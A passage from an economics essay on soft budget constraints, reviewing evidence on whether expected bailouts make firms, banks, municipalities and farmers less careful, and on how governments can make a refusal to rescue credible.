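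Regulators have imposed severe sanctions on very large banks without closing them. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The cap held back Wells Fargo's growth for years, but customers could still use their accounts, so the Federal Reserve could keep it in place until June 2025. In April 2020 it loosened the cap so that the bank could lend to small businesses under pandemic relief programmes, because the penalty was now getting in the way of help that the government wanted to provide.

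In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, and it and its parent agreed to pay about $3 billion. A federal regulator also capped the assets of its two American retail banks at $434 billion, and could make them shrink by up to 7% if they missed deadlines for fixing their controls. HSBC's failings had been similar, but officials had thought it too dangerous to charge the bank. HSBC was larger and had more links with other banks, which may explain part of the difference. But TD was the tenth-largest bank in the United States, and two global banks, Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas, had pleaded guilty in 2014 and kept their American licences.

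A conviction threatens a bank's survival mainly if the bank also loses its licence, and regulators can often let a convicted bank keep its licence. Arthur Andersen was far smaller than HSBC, but it was much harder to convict the firm without closing it, because a convicted firm could not audit public companies and clients had little use for an auditor with a ruined reputation. Whether a threat is credible therefore depends on what the particular penalty would do to the entity and the people who rely on it, as well as on the entity's size.

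An enforcer whose only penalty is ruinous may have to choose between using it and doing nothing. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) recommends that enforcers start with persuasion and warnings, then escalate through fines and criminal penalties to the loss of a licence.

| Penalty | Cost to the bank | Cost to the enforcer | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 10 | 1 | Yes |
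| Growth cap | 20 | 3 | Yes |
| Fine and growth cap | 30 | 4 | Yes |
| Loss of licence | 500 | 200 | No |

If the enforcer detects one offence in ten, the fine and cap together deter any offence that would earn the bank less than 3. Revoking the bank's licence would deter offences worth up to 50, but the bank does not believe the enforcer would do it. Any offence worth more than 3 is therefore profitable, and graduated penalties will deter such offences only if the enforcer can find a heavier penalty that it is willing to use.

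In Emons's model, an offender with limited wealth can commit two crimes. The cheapest policy for a government that can bind itself is to take all of that wealth after the first crime, but the offender then has nothing left to lose and commits the second. If the crimes are harmful or profitable enough, a government that cannot bind itself will set a lower fine for the first crime so that it can still deter the second.

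Atkinson would make fines heavier by requiring companies to issue new shares to pay them. Suppose a company worth 100 sells new shares worth 30 and gives the government the proceeds. Its old shareholders now own 70% of a company that is still worth 100 and has no new debt. The fine has not made insolvency more likely, so a prosecutor has no reason to reduce it. In Atkinson's model this stops misconduct altogether, though he assumes that prosecutors detect every offence and the fine cannot exceed what investors would pay for the new shares.

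Werle would put more weight on prosecuting managers. Imprisoning them does not reduce the bank's capital, and they cannot pass the penalty on to shareholders. But prosecutors would need evidence of what each manager knew, and a bank too large for them to credibly threaten with charges has little reason to help them find it.

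## Does expecting a rescue change behaviour?

Most of the models described so far rely on the idea that an organisation takes less care when it expects a rescue, or expects prosecutors to hold back. Kornai and Matits's Hungarian accounts show that the state covered firms' losses, but they do not test this idea because they don't show that firms would have behaved differently if it hadn't. A proper test needs some record of what managers expected before they acted, and a reason for those expectations to differ that is unrelated to how well each organisation was run.

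### Why subsidies are a poor guide to expectations

Suppose half the firms in a country lose their main export market and shrink by 5% a year, while the other half grow by 5%. The government subsidises the shrinking half. A researcher who compares the two groups will find that subsidised firms grow 10 percentage points more slowly, even if the subsidies changed nobody's behaviour. The researcher can also miss a real effect, because a careless firm that expects help may never need it.

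Djankov and Murrell (2002), in *Enterprise Restructuring in Transition*, argue that a good measure of a soft budget should capture what managers expect rather than what the government currently pays, and should concern what would happen if the firm got into trouble. Few of the studies they reviewed met both conditions. Several counted only government support, which can include subsidies that a state with price controls pays to profitable firms as well as failing ones. A study of only one kind of support may also miss the rest. In the 1990s, support came mainly through state banks in Romania and Bulgaria, unpaid taxes and social security contributions in Poland, and local tax exemptions in Russia.

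Another approach is to ask managers whether they expect a rescue. Djankov and Murrell thought a survey of 249 firms in Mongolia's privatisation programme came closest to the ideal. It asked managers to imagine a sudden fall in revenue that might force them to lay off workers, and to rate from 0 to 10 how much of the loss the government would make up. About 73% expected nothing, 13.6% expected at least half and 2.4% expected all of it. Where the central government still owned most of the firm, almost half the managers expected some help.

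*Determinants and consequences of soft budget constraints* analyses a survey of managers in 26 formerly communist countries that covered bank loans. Managers were less likely to expect leniency from the bank if it had demanded collateral, and more likely if their firm was large or had recently been in financial distress. The finding on collateral fits Dewatripont and Maskin's model, in which a lender that can recover its money by stopping has less reason to lend again. Expectations also influenced how managers responded to prices, the link Kornai's theory depends on. But even a survey can't fully separate cause from effect, since a firm that has been in distress may have learned from it that banks are lenient.

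Researchers can infer from market prices whether investors expect banks to be rescued. Hett and Schmidt (2013), in *Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations*, found that prices reflected the risks of individual firms less well as the financial crisis went on, and that investors revised their expectations of rescue when governments intervened. Letting the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail in 2008 does not seem to have restored the discipline that policymakers hoped for. This is good evidence that investors foresee rescues, but it doesn't show whether bank managers became less careful.

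### Firms after central planning

Djankov and Murrell pooled 31 analyses from 11 studies of firms in formerly communist countries, mostly covering the 1990s. Each analysis compared firms' performance, such as growth in sales or in output per worker, with some measure of how hard their budgets were. Firms with harder budgets did better. The pooled test statistic was 8.44, and a value above about 2 would rarely arise by chance. It was still 6.81 when Djankov and Murrell gave more weight to studies that had tried to deal with reverse causation, though they considered none of the attempts entirely satisfactory.

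Most of that certainty comes from pooling 31 separate statistics. The pooled figure implies that they averaged about 1.5, which would not normally count as significant. Several also come from the same study or country, so they aren't 31 independent pieces of evidence.

The estimated effects are often large. In seven Central and East European countries, firms lost about 2.7% in productivity growth because of continued soft finance. In Romania, a one-standard-deviation increase in finance from state banks was associated with 14.2% less annual growth in output per worker. That figure probably overstates the effect, because the state banks were lending to firms that were already doing badly.

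By another measure, the effect looks small. After allowing for other influences, the average correlation between hard budgets and firms' performance was 0.027 in Eastern Europe and 0.065 in the former Soviet republics outside the Baltics. Hard budgets explained less than half of 1% of the remaining differences in performance. A large average effect can produce such a weak correlation if performance varies enormously for other reasons, as it did in the 1990s.

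Carlin, Fries and colleagues (2001), in *Competition and Enterprise Performance in Transition Economies*, used a survey of 3,300 firms in 25 countries and also found that soft budgets had a broadly negative effect on restructuring and performance. But among older firms they found no significant link between performance and ownership as such, whereas Djankov and Murrell's wider review found that privatisation went with much more restructuring. Djankov and Murrell included the survey, but listed it among studies that measured support rather than expectations and used support mainly as a control variable.

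The threat of closure also seems to encourage some kinds of improvement more than others. In *Hardened Budgets and Enterprise Restructuring*, Coricelli and Djankov studied more than 4,000 Romanian firms from 1992 to 1995. Firms laid off workers when their budgets hardened, but did not go on to more active restructuring, which needs outside finance. Djankov and Murrell add that Romanian firms that lost money year after year shed fewer workers than firms that had returned to a positive cash flow, and received about 50% more bank credit relative to their revenue. We would expect this if managers relied on rescue, but also if officials were paying to protect jobs, as in Shleifer and Vishny's model.

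The same difficulty affects the best-known Chinese study. Li and Liang (1998), in *Causes of the Soft Budget Constraint*, examined why state firms lost money and whether they did anything about it. According to Djankov and Murrell's summary, the study covered 681 firms from 1980 to 1994. Removing all workers not directly involved in production would have avoided 38% of the losses, and excessive bonuses accounted for 39%. Without inefficient investments, the average profit margin would have been 2.3% instead of −8.7%. Loss-making firms did not cut back on any of these, which suggests that they expected the state to pay.

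That conclusion about expectations is an inference from what the firms did. A manager who was not allowed to dismiss workers would have kept them whether or not he expected a rescue. The 38% figure also rests on the assumption that these workers produced nothing of value, which seems wrong for at least the cleaners, who were counted along with political counsellors.

### Swedish municipalities and Californian hospitals

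Sweden offers a better test because its central government rescued municipalities so often that each one could reasonably estimate its chances of being rescued. Between 1979 and 1992 it made 1,408 discretionary payments, or about 100 a year, to fewer than 300 municipalities. In *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*, Pettersson-Lidbom (2010) tested whether municipalities borrowed more when they expected help. He estimated each municipality's expectations from its own history of rescues and from rescues of others. Going from a hard to a soft budget raised a municipality's debt by more than 20% on average.

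Rescues of other municipalities are useful evidence because a municipality doesn't control them. They are less useful if neighbouring places suffer the same slump, which could lead the government to rescue one and force another to borrow. A municipality's own history of rescues is weaker evidence, because one that needed help last year may still be in trouble. Extra borrowing isn't proof of carelessness either, since some of it may have paid for schools or roads that residents wanted. Even then, the municipality would have been relying on other taxpayers to share the cost.

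Rescues may do less harm if the recipient has to put its finances in order first. *Assist or desist?* (Dietrichson and Ellegård, 2015) studied a Swedish programme that gave grants to 36 troubled municipalities only after they had cut costs and balanced their budgets. It compared each one with a weighted combination of similar municipalities that had not taken part. The grants did not appear to weaken financial discipline over the following decade and may have improved it. Earlier case studies in several other countries had found that discipline got worse after a rescue. The difference fits Buchanan's game, because the programme made the conditional offer that his active Samaritan would like to make, and paid only once the condition had been met.

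Soft budgets can also make an organisation indifferent to opportunities. In 1990 California began paying hospitals extra for treating large numbers of poor patients. In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000), Mark Duggan found that private hospitals, including charitable ones, responded by attracting more of the profitable patients. Public hospitals did not, because the local governments that owned them cut their own funding as the new money arrived. These hospitals had little reason to earn more, just as a Hungarian firm had little reason to make a profit that the state would take away. But the study doesn't test whether public hospitals run up deficits because they expect their owners to cover them.

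### German banks and the chance of rescue

Between 1995 and 2006, about 8% of German banks were in serious trouble in an average year, and roughly three quarters of those received new capital. The money came from insurance funds run by the banks' own associations, not from the federal government. A troubled bank that received no capital had to merge with a healthier one.

Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, used records of all these rescues and forced mergers to test whether banks with a better chance of rescue got into trouble more often. They first estimated how likely each bank, including healthy ones, was to receive capital if it got into trouble. Some of the information they used should affect the rescuer's decisions but not the bank's. For example, rescues were less common when the state was holding an election, and more common where the funds had rescued a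 larger share of troubled banks the year before. An earlier version, Dam and Koetter (2011), *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, describes the method in detail.

Banks with a higher expected chance of rescue did get into trouble more often. In the published version of the paper, a rise of two standard deviations in the expected chance of rescue increased the probability of getting into trouble from 6.6% to 9.4%, or by about 40%. In the earlier version, a rise of that size meant going from about a 38% chance of rescue to 89%. A banking regulator would consider this a large effect, but it is much smaller than in the first numerical example, where an entity that expected rescue failed five times as often as one that took care.

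One weakness is that the records count a bank as in trouble only if it received capital or had to merge. Suppose that in each of two regions, six banks in every hundred are heading for failure, and the insurance fund saves four of them. The fund in the second region also rescues three banks that would have recovered without help. The recorded share of banks in trouble will be 6% in the first region and 9% in the second, and the apparent chance of rescue will be 67% in the first and 78% in the second, although the banks are equally risky. Dam and Koetter had to assume that every rescued bank would otherwise have disappeared.

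They also tried measures that do not depend on this assumption. Banks with a better chance of rescue had more bad loans and were closer to insolvency, although their core capital was no different. These results make the generous-fund explanation less likely. A direct effect of politics on lending is harder to rule out, since local politicians often sit on the boards of German savings banks and may encourage risky loans as well as rescues.

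Dam and Koetter also looked at what supervisors had done to the banks. Action aimed at managers, such as dismissing them, weakened the link between expected rescue and risk. Penalties weakened it less, and warnings and restrictions on a bank's business did not weaken it. This fits Werle's argument for punishing managers, because a rescue can save a bank without saving its manager's job. But supervisors chose which banks to discipline, so some of the difference may reflect the kinds of banks they chose.

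### What happened when Germany removed a guarantee

In July 2001, after private banks had complained about unfair competition, Germany agreed with the European Commission to end state guarantees for its public banks. These were the local savings banks and the much larger Landesbanken, regional banks that savings banks and state governments owned together. The change did not follow a banking crisis, so it provides a rare test of how banks behave when they lose their protection. The transition was long, however, and the banks could still issue guaranteed bonds until July 2005, provided the bonds matured by the end of 2015.

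*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) uses the accounts of all 452 savings banks in the national association and 87,702 of their business customers, and scores each customer's financial strength. After the guarantees were removed, the average borrower's score was 7.7% higher, the average loan was 17.5% smaller and interest rates were 0.88 percentage points higher relative to government bonds. The banks whose customers had been riskiest before 2001 changed most. Savings banks dropped some of their weaker customers and were even stricter with new ones.

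These banks were small, so they could not count on their size to bring a government rescue. Gropp and colleagues also compared them with 877 other German banks that never had the guarantee. The table gives the logarithm of each group's average distance from insolvency, so a higher figure means safer banks.

| Banks | 1995–2000 | 2001–2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings banks, which lost the guarantee | 3.18 | 3.68 | +0.50 |
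| Other banks | 4.26 | 3.62 | −0.64 |

The savings banks became safer by 1.14 relative to the other banks, but more than half of this difference came from the other banks becoming riskier. Germany went into recession in 2002, and Gropp and colleagues use the other banks to estimate what would have happened to the savings banks without the reform. This comparison may exaggerate the reform's effect, because if a savings bank turned away a risky customer who then borrowed from a competitor, the same loan would count as a reduction in risk at one bank and an increase at the other.

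The pressure on savings banks came partly from their lenders. In the weeks around the announcement, the interest premium on savings banks' bonds rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points, while the premium on other banks' bonds hardly changed. The savings banks also came to rely more on insured deposits and less on money from investors who could lose it. A guarantee can therefore encourage risk even if a bank's managers never think about rescue, because lenders stop monitoring the bank.

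### The banks that took more risk

Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, reached the opposite conclusion about the savings banks. They found that the savings banks' borrowing costs rose because the Landesbanken passed on their own higher costs. With less future profit to protect, the savings banks took more risk. The two studies are hard to reconcile, because Gropp and colleagues found that savings banks had safer borrowers in regions where the Landesbank's credit rating had fallen furthest, while Körner and Schnabel's explanation implies that borrowers there should be riskier.

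The Landesbanken moved towards riskier customers. In *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives*, Fischer, Hainz and colleagues (2014) examined 1,578 loans to German companies, most of which several banks had made together. Before July 2001, the Landesbanken's borrowers were about as risky as those of other banks. Afterwards they were riskier, yet the Landesbanken did not charge them more. Other banks raised their interest margins by 0.54 percentage points relative to the Landesbanken. The Landesbanken that expected the largest falls in their credit ratings lent to the riskiest companies and kept a larger share of the loans they arranged than before.

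Losing a guarantee can encourage a bank to take risks because the bank becomes less valuable to its owners. For example, suppose a bank's future profits are worth 30 to its owners, and 10 of this comes from cheap borrowing under a guarantee. A gamble would add 5 to this year's profit but carry a 20% chance that the bank closes. With the guarantee, the owners would lose 6 on average from the risk of closure, which is more than the 5 they would gain, so they refuse the gamble. Without it, the bank's future profits are worth only 20 and the average loss falls to 4, so they accept.

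The example assumes that a guaranteed bank can still close. If the owners expected a rescue that would keep the bank and its profits intact, they would gamble regardless of whether those profits were worth 20 or 30. A promise to repay a bank's creditors gives its owners more to lose, whereas a promise to keep the bank open protects them from that loss. This difference could explain why the evidence on guarantees is more mixed than Dam and Koetter's evidence on rescues. The German guarantees made both promises, although a bank in trouble might still have to merge.

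Fischer and colleagues blame the four-year transition period for what the Landesbanken did. The banks knew at once that they would be less profitable in future, but their creditors had little reason to watch them more closely while new bonds were still guaranteed. The Landesbanken used the period to borrow heavily, and invested some of the money abroad in the kinds of securities that lost value in the 2007–2008 crisis. This does not explain why the savings banks in Gropp and colleagues' study, which had the same transition period, became safer. They relied much more on deposits, which insurance still covered, so they had less need to raise guaranteed money while they could.

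The Landesbanken are also a less clear test of what happens when nobody expects a rescue. Only eight of them appear in the loan data. They remained large, state-owned and important to the financial system, so creditors could still reasonably expect the government to help, even though it no longer had a legal duty to.

Guarantees may also affect banks that don't have them. *The impact of state guarantees on banks' risk-taking* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2006) found that protected banks did not take more risk but their competitors did. A protected bank can offer cheaper loans, which reduces its competitors' profits and leaves them with less to lose if they fail. If this were the main effect in Germany, unprotected banks should have become safer after 2001. They became riskier, though the recession may have hidden any improvement.

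### Farmers and homeowners

American farmers can buy crop insurance, but Congress has also often paid them disaster aid after a bad harvest. In *Does the Samaritan's Dilemma Matter?* (2018), Tatyana Deryugina and Barrett Kirwan found that when farmers expected more aid, they bought less insurance, spent less on inputs such as fertiliser, and earned less revenue from their crops. The declines in input spending and revenue are better evidence of whether farmers take less care with their crops. The government pays more than half of the average insurance premium, so a farmer who drops his insurance may only be replacing one kind of public support with another.

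*Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Flood Insurance?* (Carolyn Kousky, Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky, 2018) found that after disaster grants, homeowners bought smaller amounts of flood cover, but the number of policies did not fall. Many recipients of federal aid have to buy flood insurance as a condition of the aid, which probably kept the number up. The study measures how people respond to aid that has already arrived, so it captures only part of how they might act when they expect it. Homeowners who buy less cover also don't necessarily take less care of their houses, since they might still raise the boiler above the flood line.

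### How well the effect is established

The evidence is most consistent where rescues are frequent and the organisation itself survives. When budgets were soft, firms in many formerly communist countries adjusted less and Swedish municipalities borrowed more. Reverse causation is unlikely to explain all of these results, but it makes the size of the effect on firms particularly uncertain. Pettersson-Lidbom's 20% estimate for municipalities is more useful because it rests partly on rescues that the municipality did not bring about.

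Expecting a rescue has a moderate effect on German banks, and most of the banks that got into trouble would probably have done so anyway. Researchers still disagree about the effect of removing a guarantee, even when they have studied the same banks. Disaster grants seem to have had only a limited effect on flood insurance, partly because the government made insurance a condition of aid.

These studies are much less informative about an organisation that has no close equivalent and has never failed. A Swedish municipality could look at hundreds of others to judge its chances of rescue, and a German bank could look at what its insurance fund had done the year before. The managers of a unique organisation would have to guess and might be too hopeful or too cautious. The studies also mostly measure financial decisions, such as how much to borrow or whom to lend to. They do not measure whether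 an organisation that expects a rescue spends less on preventing accidents, or whether a company that expects prosecutors to be lenient breaks the law more often.

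## Ways to make a refusal believable

A government can announce that it will never rescue another firm, but the announcement alone does not change what it will want when the next firm fails. In the first numerical example, the enforcer still loses 100 if it stands aside and 30 if it rescues, whatever it has announced.

One way to make a refusal believable is to ensure that the enforcer would lose something by giving in. If a minister has staked her career on refusing, she loses her job as well as the money if she grants a rescue, though in the example the job would have to be worth at least 70 to her. Most other devices also affect how the cost of a rescue compares with the damage from a failure. Some give the decision to a person who weighs the two differently, some make a rescue more expensive or harder to arrange, and some reduce the damage from a failure. An enforcer can also help before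 the entity has had a chance to be careless, or leave it unsure whether it will be rescued.

### Giving the decision to somebody else

The lender in the earlier example funded poor projects a second time because it counted the managers' gains as well as money. If it lets a private bank that cares only about money decide instead, the bank liquidates poor projects, because it gets 0.5 from liquidating one and only 0.1 from finishing it. Managers with poor projects then stop applying, and if half of all projects are good, the average value per project in the pool rises from 0.2 to 0.4. That average includes the managers' gains, so the original lender does better by its own measure when it hands the decision to the bank.

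Central banking is the best-known application. Unexpected inflation can raise employment for a while, because wages take time to catch up. Once people expect it, they build it into wages and prices, and the country gets inflation without the extra employment. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about stable inflation than society does. But such a banker does too little for employment when a large shock hits, so Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

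The same trade-off appears if we add a crisis to the first numerical example. Suppose nine failures in ten cost the enforcer 100, as before, but one in ten happens during a financial crisis and costs 400. A rescue still costs 30. The enforcer can keep the decision, give it to an agent who dislikes rescues enough to treat each one as costing 130, or give it to an agent who never rescues.

| Who decides | Ordinary failure | Failure in a crisis | Entity's conduct | Enforcer's average cost |
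|---|---|---|---|---|
| The enforcer | Rescue | Rescue | No care | 15 |
| Agent who dislikes rescues | Refusal | Rescue | Care | 9.3 |
| Agent who never rescues | Refusal | Refusal | Care | 13 |

The entity takes care under the second arrangement because it expects a refusal nine times in ten. It would stop taking care if it could arrange to fail mainly in crises, for example by making the same bets as every other firm. Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer described this problem among banks in *Too Many to Fail* (2007).

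Schmidtchen's conclusion that only delegation solves the Samaritan's dilemma assumes that the agent keeps control of the decision. Once an entity has failed, the enforcer in the first example would gain 70 by overruling an agent who refuses. Rogoff's 1986 conference paper, *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, discusses the objection that a central bank is a "mere veil" that the government will push aside as soon as the two disagree. Rogoff thought this hard to dismiss, but pointed out that hearings and debates slow a legislature down. Some members also benefit from the bank's decision and will use every chance to stall. If the whole legislature wanted to overrule the bank, nobody would stall and the protection would disappear.

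Surprise inflation works only briefly, so a legislature that needs a year to take back control of a central bank has little to gain from doing so. Delay protects a refusal to rescue only if the entity fails before the delay is over, and legislatures can move quickly in an emergency. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Congress rejected a $700 billion rescue programme for the financial system on 29 September and passed a revised version four days later.

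The US president's power over agencies has recently grown. Since 1935, the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to stop presidents from firing members of independent agencies without good cause. It abandoned that position in June 2026 in the case of Rebecca Slaughter, a Federal Trade Commission member whom President Trump had dismissed. Presidents may now dismiss the heads of such agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve (Sherman 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*). The court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in office while she contests her dismissal, but only by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts added that Trump could try again if he gave her proper notice and a chance to respond.

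An American agency other than the Federal Reserve is therefore poorly placed to maintain a refusal that a president may later regret. The Federal Reserve's independence is more secure, but it does not have narrow aims in Rogoff's sense when a large bank fails. It is responsible for financial stability, so it must consider most of the damage that makes it hard to refuse a rescue.

The government can also give the agent a contract that penalises him for giving way. Bennett McCallum's *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) argues that such contracts merely relocate the problem, because the government has to enforce the penalty and has the same reasons to be lenient. A minister who is relieved that the agent rescued a firm will not want to dock the agent's pay for it. The objection is weaker if somebody else can enforce the contract, such as a court where a rival firm or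 a taxpayer can sue.

It can also be hard to know which agent to choose. *Samaritan agents* (2003) asks whether an aid donor should hand its budget to an agent who minds inequality less than the donor does, since that agent would find it easier to disappoint poor countries. The answer depends on the donor, because one that does not care much about redistribution may gain from committing itself to give more to countries where aid is less productive, and a tougher agent is not an obvious choice for that. Aid is also usually distributed by organisations whose purpose is to give money away, and they are unlikely to be good at refusing. *The Samaritan bureaucracy in international transfers* argues that passing aid through bureaucracies committed to making transfers can prop up corrupt governments and worsen social conflict.

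### Making a rescue harder to arrange

Dewatripont and Maskin argue that capitalist firms get fewer rescues because credit comes from many lenders. A lender without money cannot pay again, but finishing a poor project is worth more than it costs, so it is less obvious why another lender doesn't step in. Maskin and Xu set out the argument with two banks that have one unit of money each. The version below uses figures chosen to match the earlier example in which an unfinished project is worth nothing.

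1. The first bank lends its only unit and then finds that the project is poor. The manager needs another unit, so he has to ask the second bank.
2. A finished project pays either 2.75 or nothing. The first bank can improve the odds by supervising the manager early on, and it costs the bank about 1.72p² to make the chance of success p.
3. A single large bank, which would keep the whole return, chooses a chance of 80%. The project then brings in 2.2 on average and supervision costs 1.1, which leaves 1.1. Since this is more than the second outlay of 1, the large bank pays again.
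4. With two banks, the second cannot see how well the first has supervised, so it can only ask for a fixed share of any success. Suppose it asks for half. The first bank now has half as much to gain from supervision and chooses a chance of only 40%. The second bank can expect 0.55 back for its 1.
5. A larger share would make the first bank supervise even less, and a smaller one would give the second bank less of each success, so 0.55 is the most it can get. It refuses, and managers who foresee this do not apply for money for poor projects.

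The refusal depends on the second bank not knowing how well the first bank supervised the borrower. If the banks shared their supervision records, they could divide the returns in a way that rewarded good supervision, and the second bank might lend. Sharing information between lenders can therefore make rescues more likely.

Dividing credit among lenders also fails if somebody can bring them back together, as the Federal Reserve Bank of New York did for Long-Term Capital Management, or if a government provides the missing money itself. Maskin and Xu conclude that a socialist economy could not harden budgets by letting its firms compete while the state remained the only lender. Hungary's experience after 1968 fits this conclusion, but a government's dislike of closures could also explain it.

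Relying on lenders who cannot pay twice also has a drawback, because some slow projects are worth funding from the start and will struggle to get money from such lenders. Dewatripont and Maskin accepted that decentralised credit favours quick returns too much.

The most direct way to make a rescue harder is to forbid it. *Contradiction, Circumvention and Conceptual Gymnastics* summarises two such bans in the European Union's treaties. Article 123 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bars the European Central Bank from lending to governments or buying debt directly from them, and Article 125, the "no bailout" clause, bars the Union and its members from taking on another member's commitments. Investors do not seem to have worried much about the second ban, since Greece could borrow before 2008 at interest rates only slightly above Germany's.

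In May 2010, when Greece could no longer borrow at rates it could afford, the other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund agreed to lend it €110 billion. The euro countries then set up a permanent rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism. Thomas Pringle, a member of the Irish parliament, challenged the fund, and in November 2012 the European Court of Justice ruled that it was lawful. The court reasoned that a country that receives a loan still owes its old debts and owes the new one too, so nobody has taken on its commitments. The court allowed such help if it was indispensable to the stability of the whole euro area and came with strict conditions that would push the borrower towards sound budgets.

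European Law Blog's *To bail out or not to bail out* (2012) argued that the stakes were too high for the court to strike down the fund, but that the court needed "some serious legal acrobatics" to approve it. The conditions the court set make sense as policy, because the borrower gets help only if it reforms. But a rule that permits rescues when they are indispensable to stability permits them in just those cases where failure would do great damage and a refusal was hardest to believe. Rogoff had warned that a rule without exceptions cannot deal with unforeseen events, and that a vague exception invites abuse.

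The ban did influence how Europe helped. Greece received conditional loans instead of gifts, and in 2012 its private bondholders had to give up more than half the face value of their bonds. A ban on one kind of help also makes other kinds more attractive. The European Central Bank could not buy bonds directly from governments, but from May 2010 it bought them from investors, and the court later approved its plans to buy more this way.

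The United States, by contrast, came to refuse state bailouts without any ban on them. The federal government took over the states' debts from the War of Independence in 1790, and did so again after the War of 1812. In the 1820s and 1830s, states borrowed heavily to build canals and railways, expecting to repay the loans from tolls and similar revenue without new taxes. After a financial panic in 1837 and a long recession, eight states and the territory of Florida defaulted. Henning and Kessler (2012), in *Fiscal federalism*, describe how the indebted states asked Congress to take over their debts, citing the earlier cases. British and Dutch investors, who held 70% of the debt in default, insisted that the federal government had implicitly guaranteed it.

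Congress refused, and as a result the prices of bonds from even well-run states fell, European lenders cut off the federal government in 1842, and the former president John Quincy Adams seems to have thought another war with Britain was likely. Henning and Kessler give four reasons why Congress could still refuse: most of the money had gone to local projects, American banks held few of the bonds, financially sound states outnumbered those deep in debt, and the country no longer depended on foreign capital as it had in 1790. In the first numerical example's terms, L was lower than for the earlier requests.

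Most of the defaulting states eventually repaid all or most of what they owed. Maryland stopped paying in 1841, resumed in 1847 and could borrow in London again two years later, though defaulters paid higher interest than other states. During the 1840s and 1850s many states, including some that had never defaulted, adopted rules requiring balanced budgets, and three quarters of the states eventually had them. According to Henning and Kessler, the federal government had never denied a state's request for a bailout before 1840 and has granted only one such request since, in special circumstances, although no law prevents bailouts.

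According to a Hoover Institution essay on the same events, a second bailout would probably have led the federal government to take control of the states' taxes to prevent a third. The refusal damaged the federal government's own credit for a time but gave the states a reason to discipline themselves. Other kinds of federal support later made the refusal easier to sustain. The foreword to Henning and Kessler's essay notes that states can live with strict budget rules because the federal government spends more in recessions and deals with insolvent banks. A euro country in 2010 had no such help and had to rescue its own banks.

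The comparison suggests that the damage from a failure mattered more than the law. Europe lent the money despite a ban, while Congress refused even though it had no ban and two precedents for paying. Two cases 170 years apart cannot settle the point, but they fit the simple inequality. Rules may work better when an organisation chooses them for itself. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* argues that a charity can limit the dilemma by writing binding rules for its own giving, based on the history of an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s.

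### Making failure less damaging

If L falls from 100 to 25 in the first numerical example, refusing costs less than the 30 needed for a rescue, so the threat is credible without any ban or agent. The entity then takes care and fails one time in ten, and the enforcer loses 2.5 on average instead of 15. Reducing L this far is therefore worth up to 12.5 per entity. A smaller reduction may achieve nothing. If L falls only to 35, the enforcer still rescues, so the entity is still careless and the average cost is still 15.

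Competition is one way to reduce L. The monopolist in Segal's model could pass up a worthwhile investment and extract a subsidy because its closure would cost society 40. Suppose a rival could take over most of its customers, so that closure would cost only 3. The monopolist needs at least 5 to cover its losses, which is more than its survival is worth to the government. It would get no subsidy, so it would make the investment.

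New firms can also make a rescue less attractive by competing for the money. If a bank with one unit left to lend can get 1.1 from finishing a poor project or 1.3 from a promising new borrower, it will abandon the poor project. Berglof and Roland's work on banks in former communist countries suggests that this discipline was weak there because a bank with few good new borrowers loses little by continuing to fund its old ones.

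A rival can replace a failing firm only if the rival has spare capacity and has escaped the same shock, and if customers can switch in time. Competition can also encourage banks to take risks by leaving them with less to lose. The end of state guarantees may have had the same effect on the Landesbanken.

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tried to directly reduce the damage from bank failures. Large banks now write resolution plans that explain how the authorities could take them over and keep payments running. The largest must also issue loss-absorbing debt, which the authorities can cancel or turn into shares. The table shows a bank whose assets fall in value by 15.

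| | Before the loss | After the loss | After the authorities step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 85 | 85 |
| Deposits | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Loss-absorbing debt | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Shareholders' stake | 8 | −7 | 5 |

The old shareholders lose everything, and the holders of the debt exchange a claim of 12 for a bank worth 5. Depositors lose nothing, and the bank can open the next day. Without this debt, the bank might have had to close, and a government that wanted to protect the bank's customers would have had to protect its investors too.

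The failure of Silicon Valley Bank was a test of how far such arrangements reached in the United States. The bank had assets of about $209 billion, many of them long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. About 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit of $250,000. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and the authorities closed the bank the next morning. Only a few American banks had to issue loss-absorbing debt, and Silicon Valley Bank was not one of them, so its uninsured depositors faced losses.

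Requiring several people to approve a rescue does little to prevent one if they all fear the same disaster. Since 1991, American law has made it hard to rescue uninsured depositors by requiring the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to deal with each failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. The exception, for failures that threaten the wider financial system, needs two-thirds majorities on the boards of both the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, and the agreement of the treasury secretary after consulting the president. By the evening of Sunday 12 March 2023, both boards and the treasury secretary had agreed to protect every depositor at two failed banks, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank.

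The rescue also cost the government little. That November the FDIC estimated that covering uninsured deposits at the two banks would cost $16.3 billion, which it would recover through a levy on other banks. The levy spares taxpayers, but it also removes one of the government's reasons to refuse a rescue.

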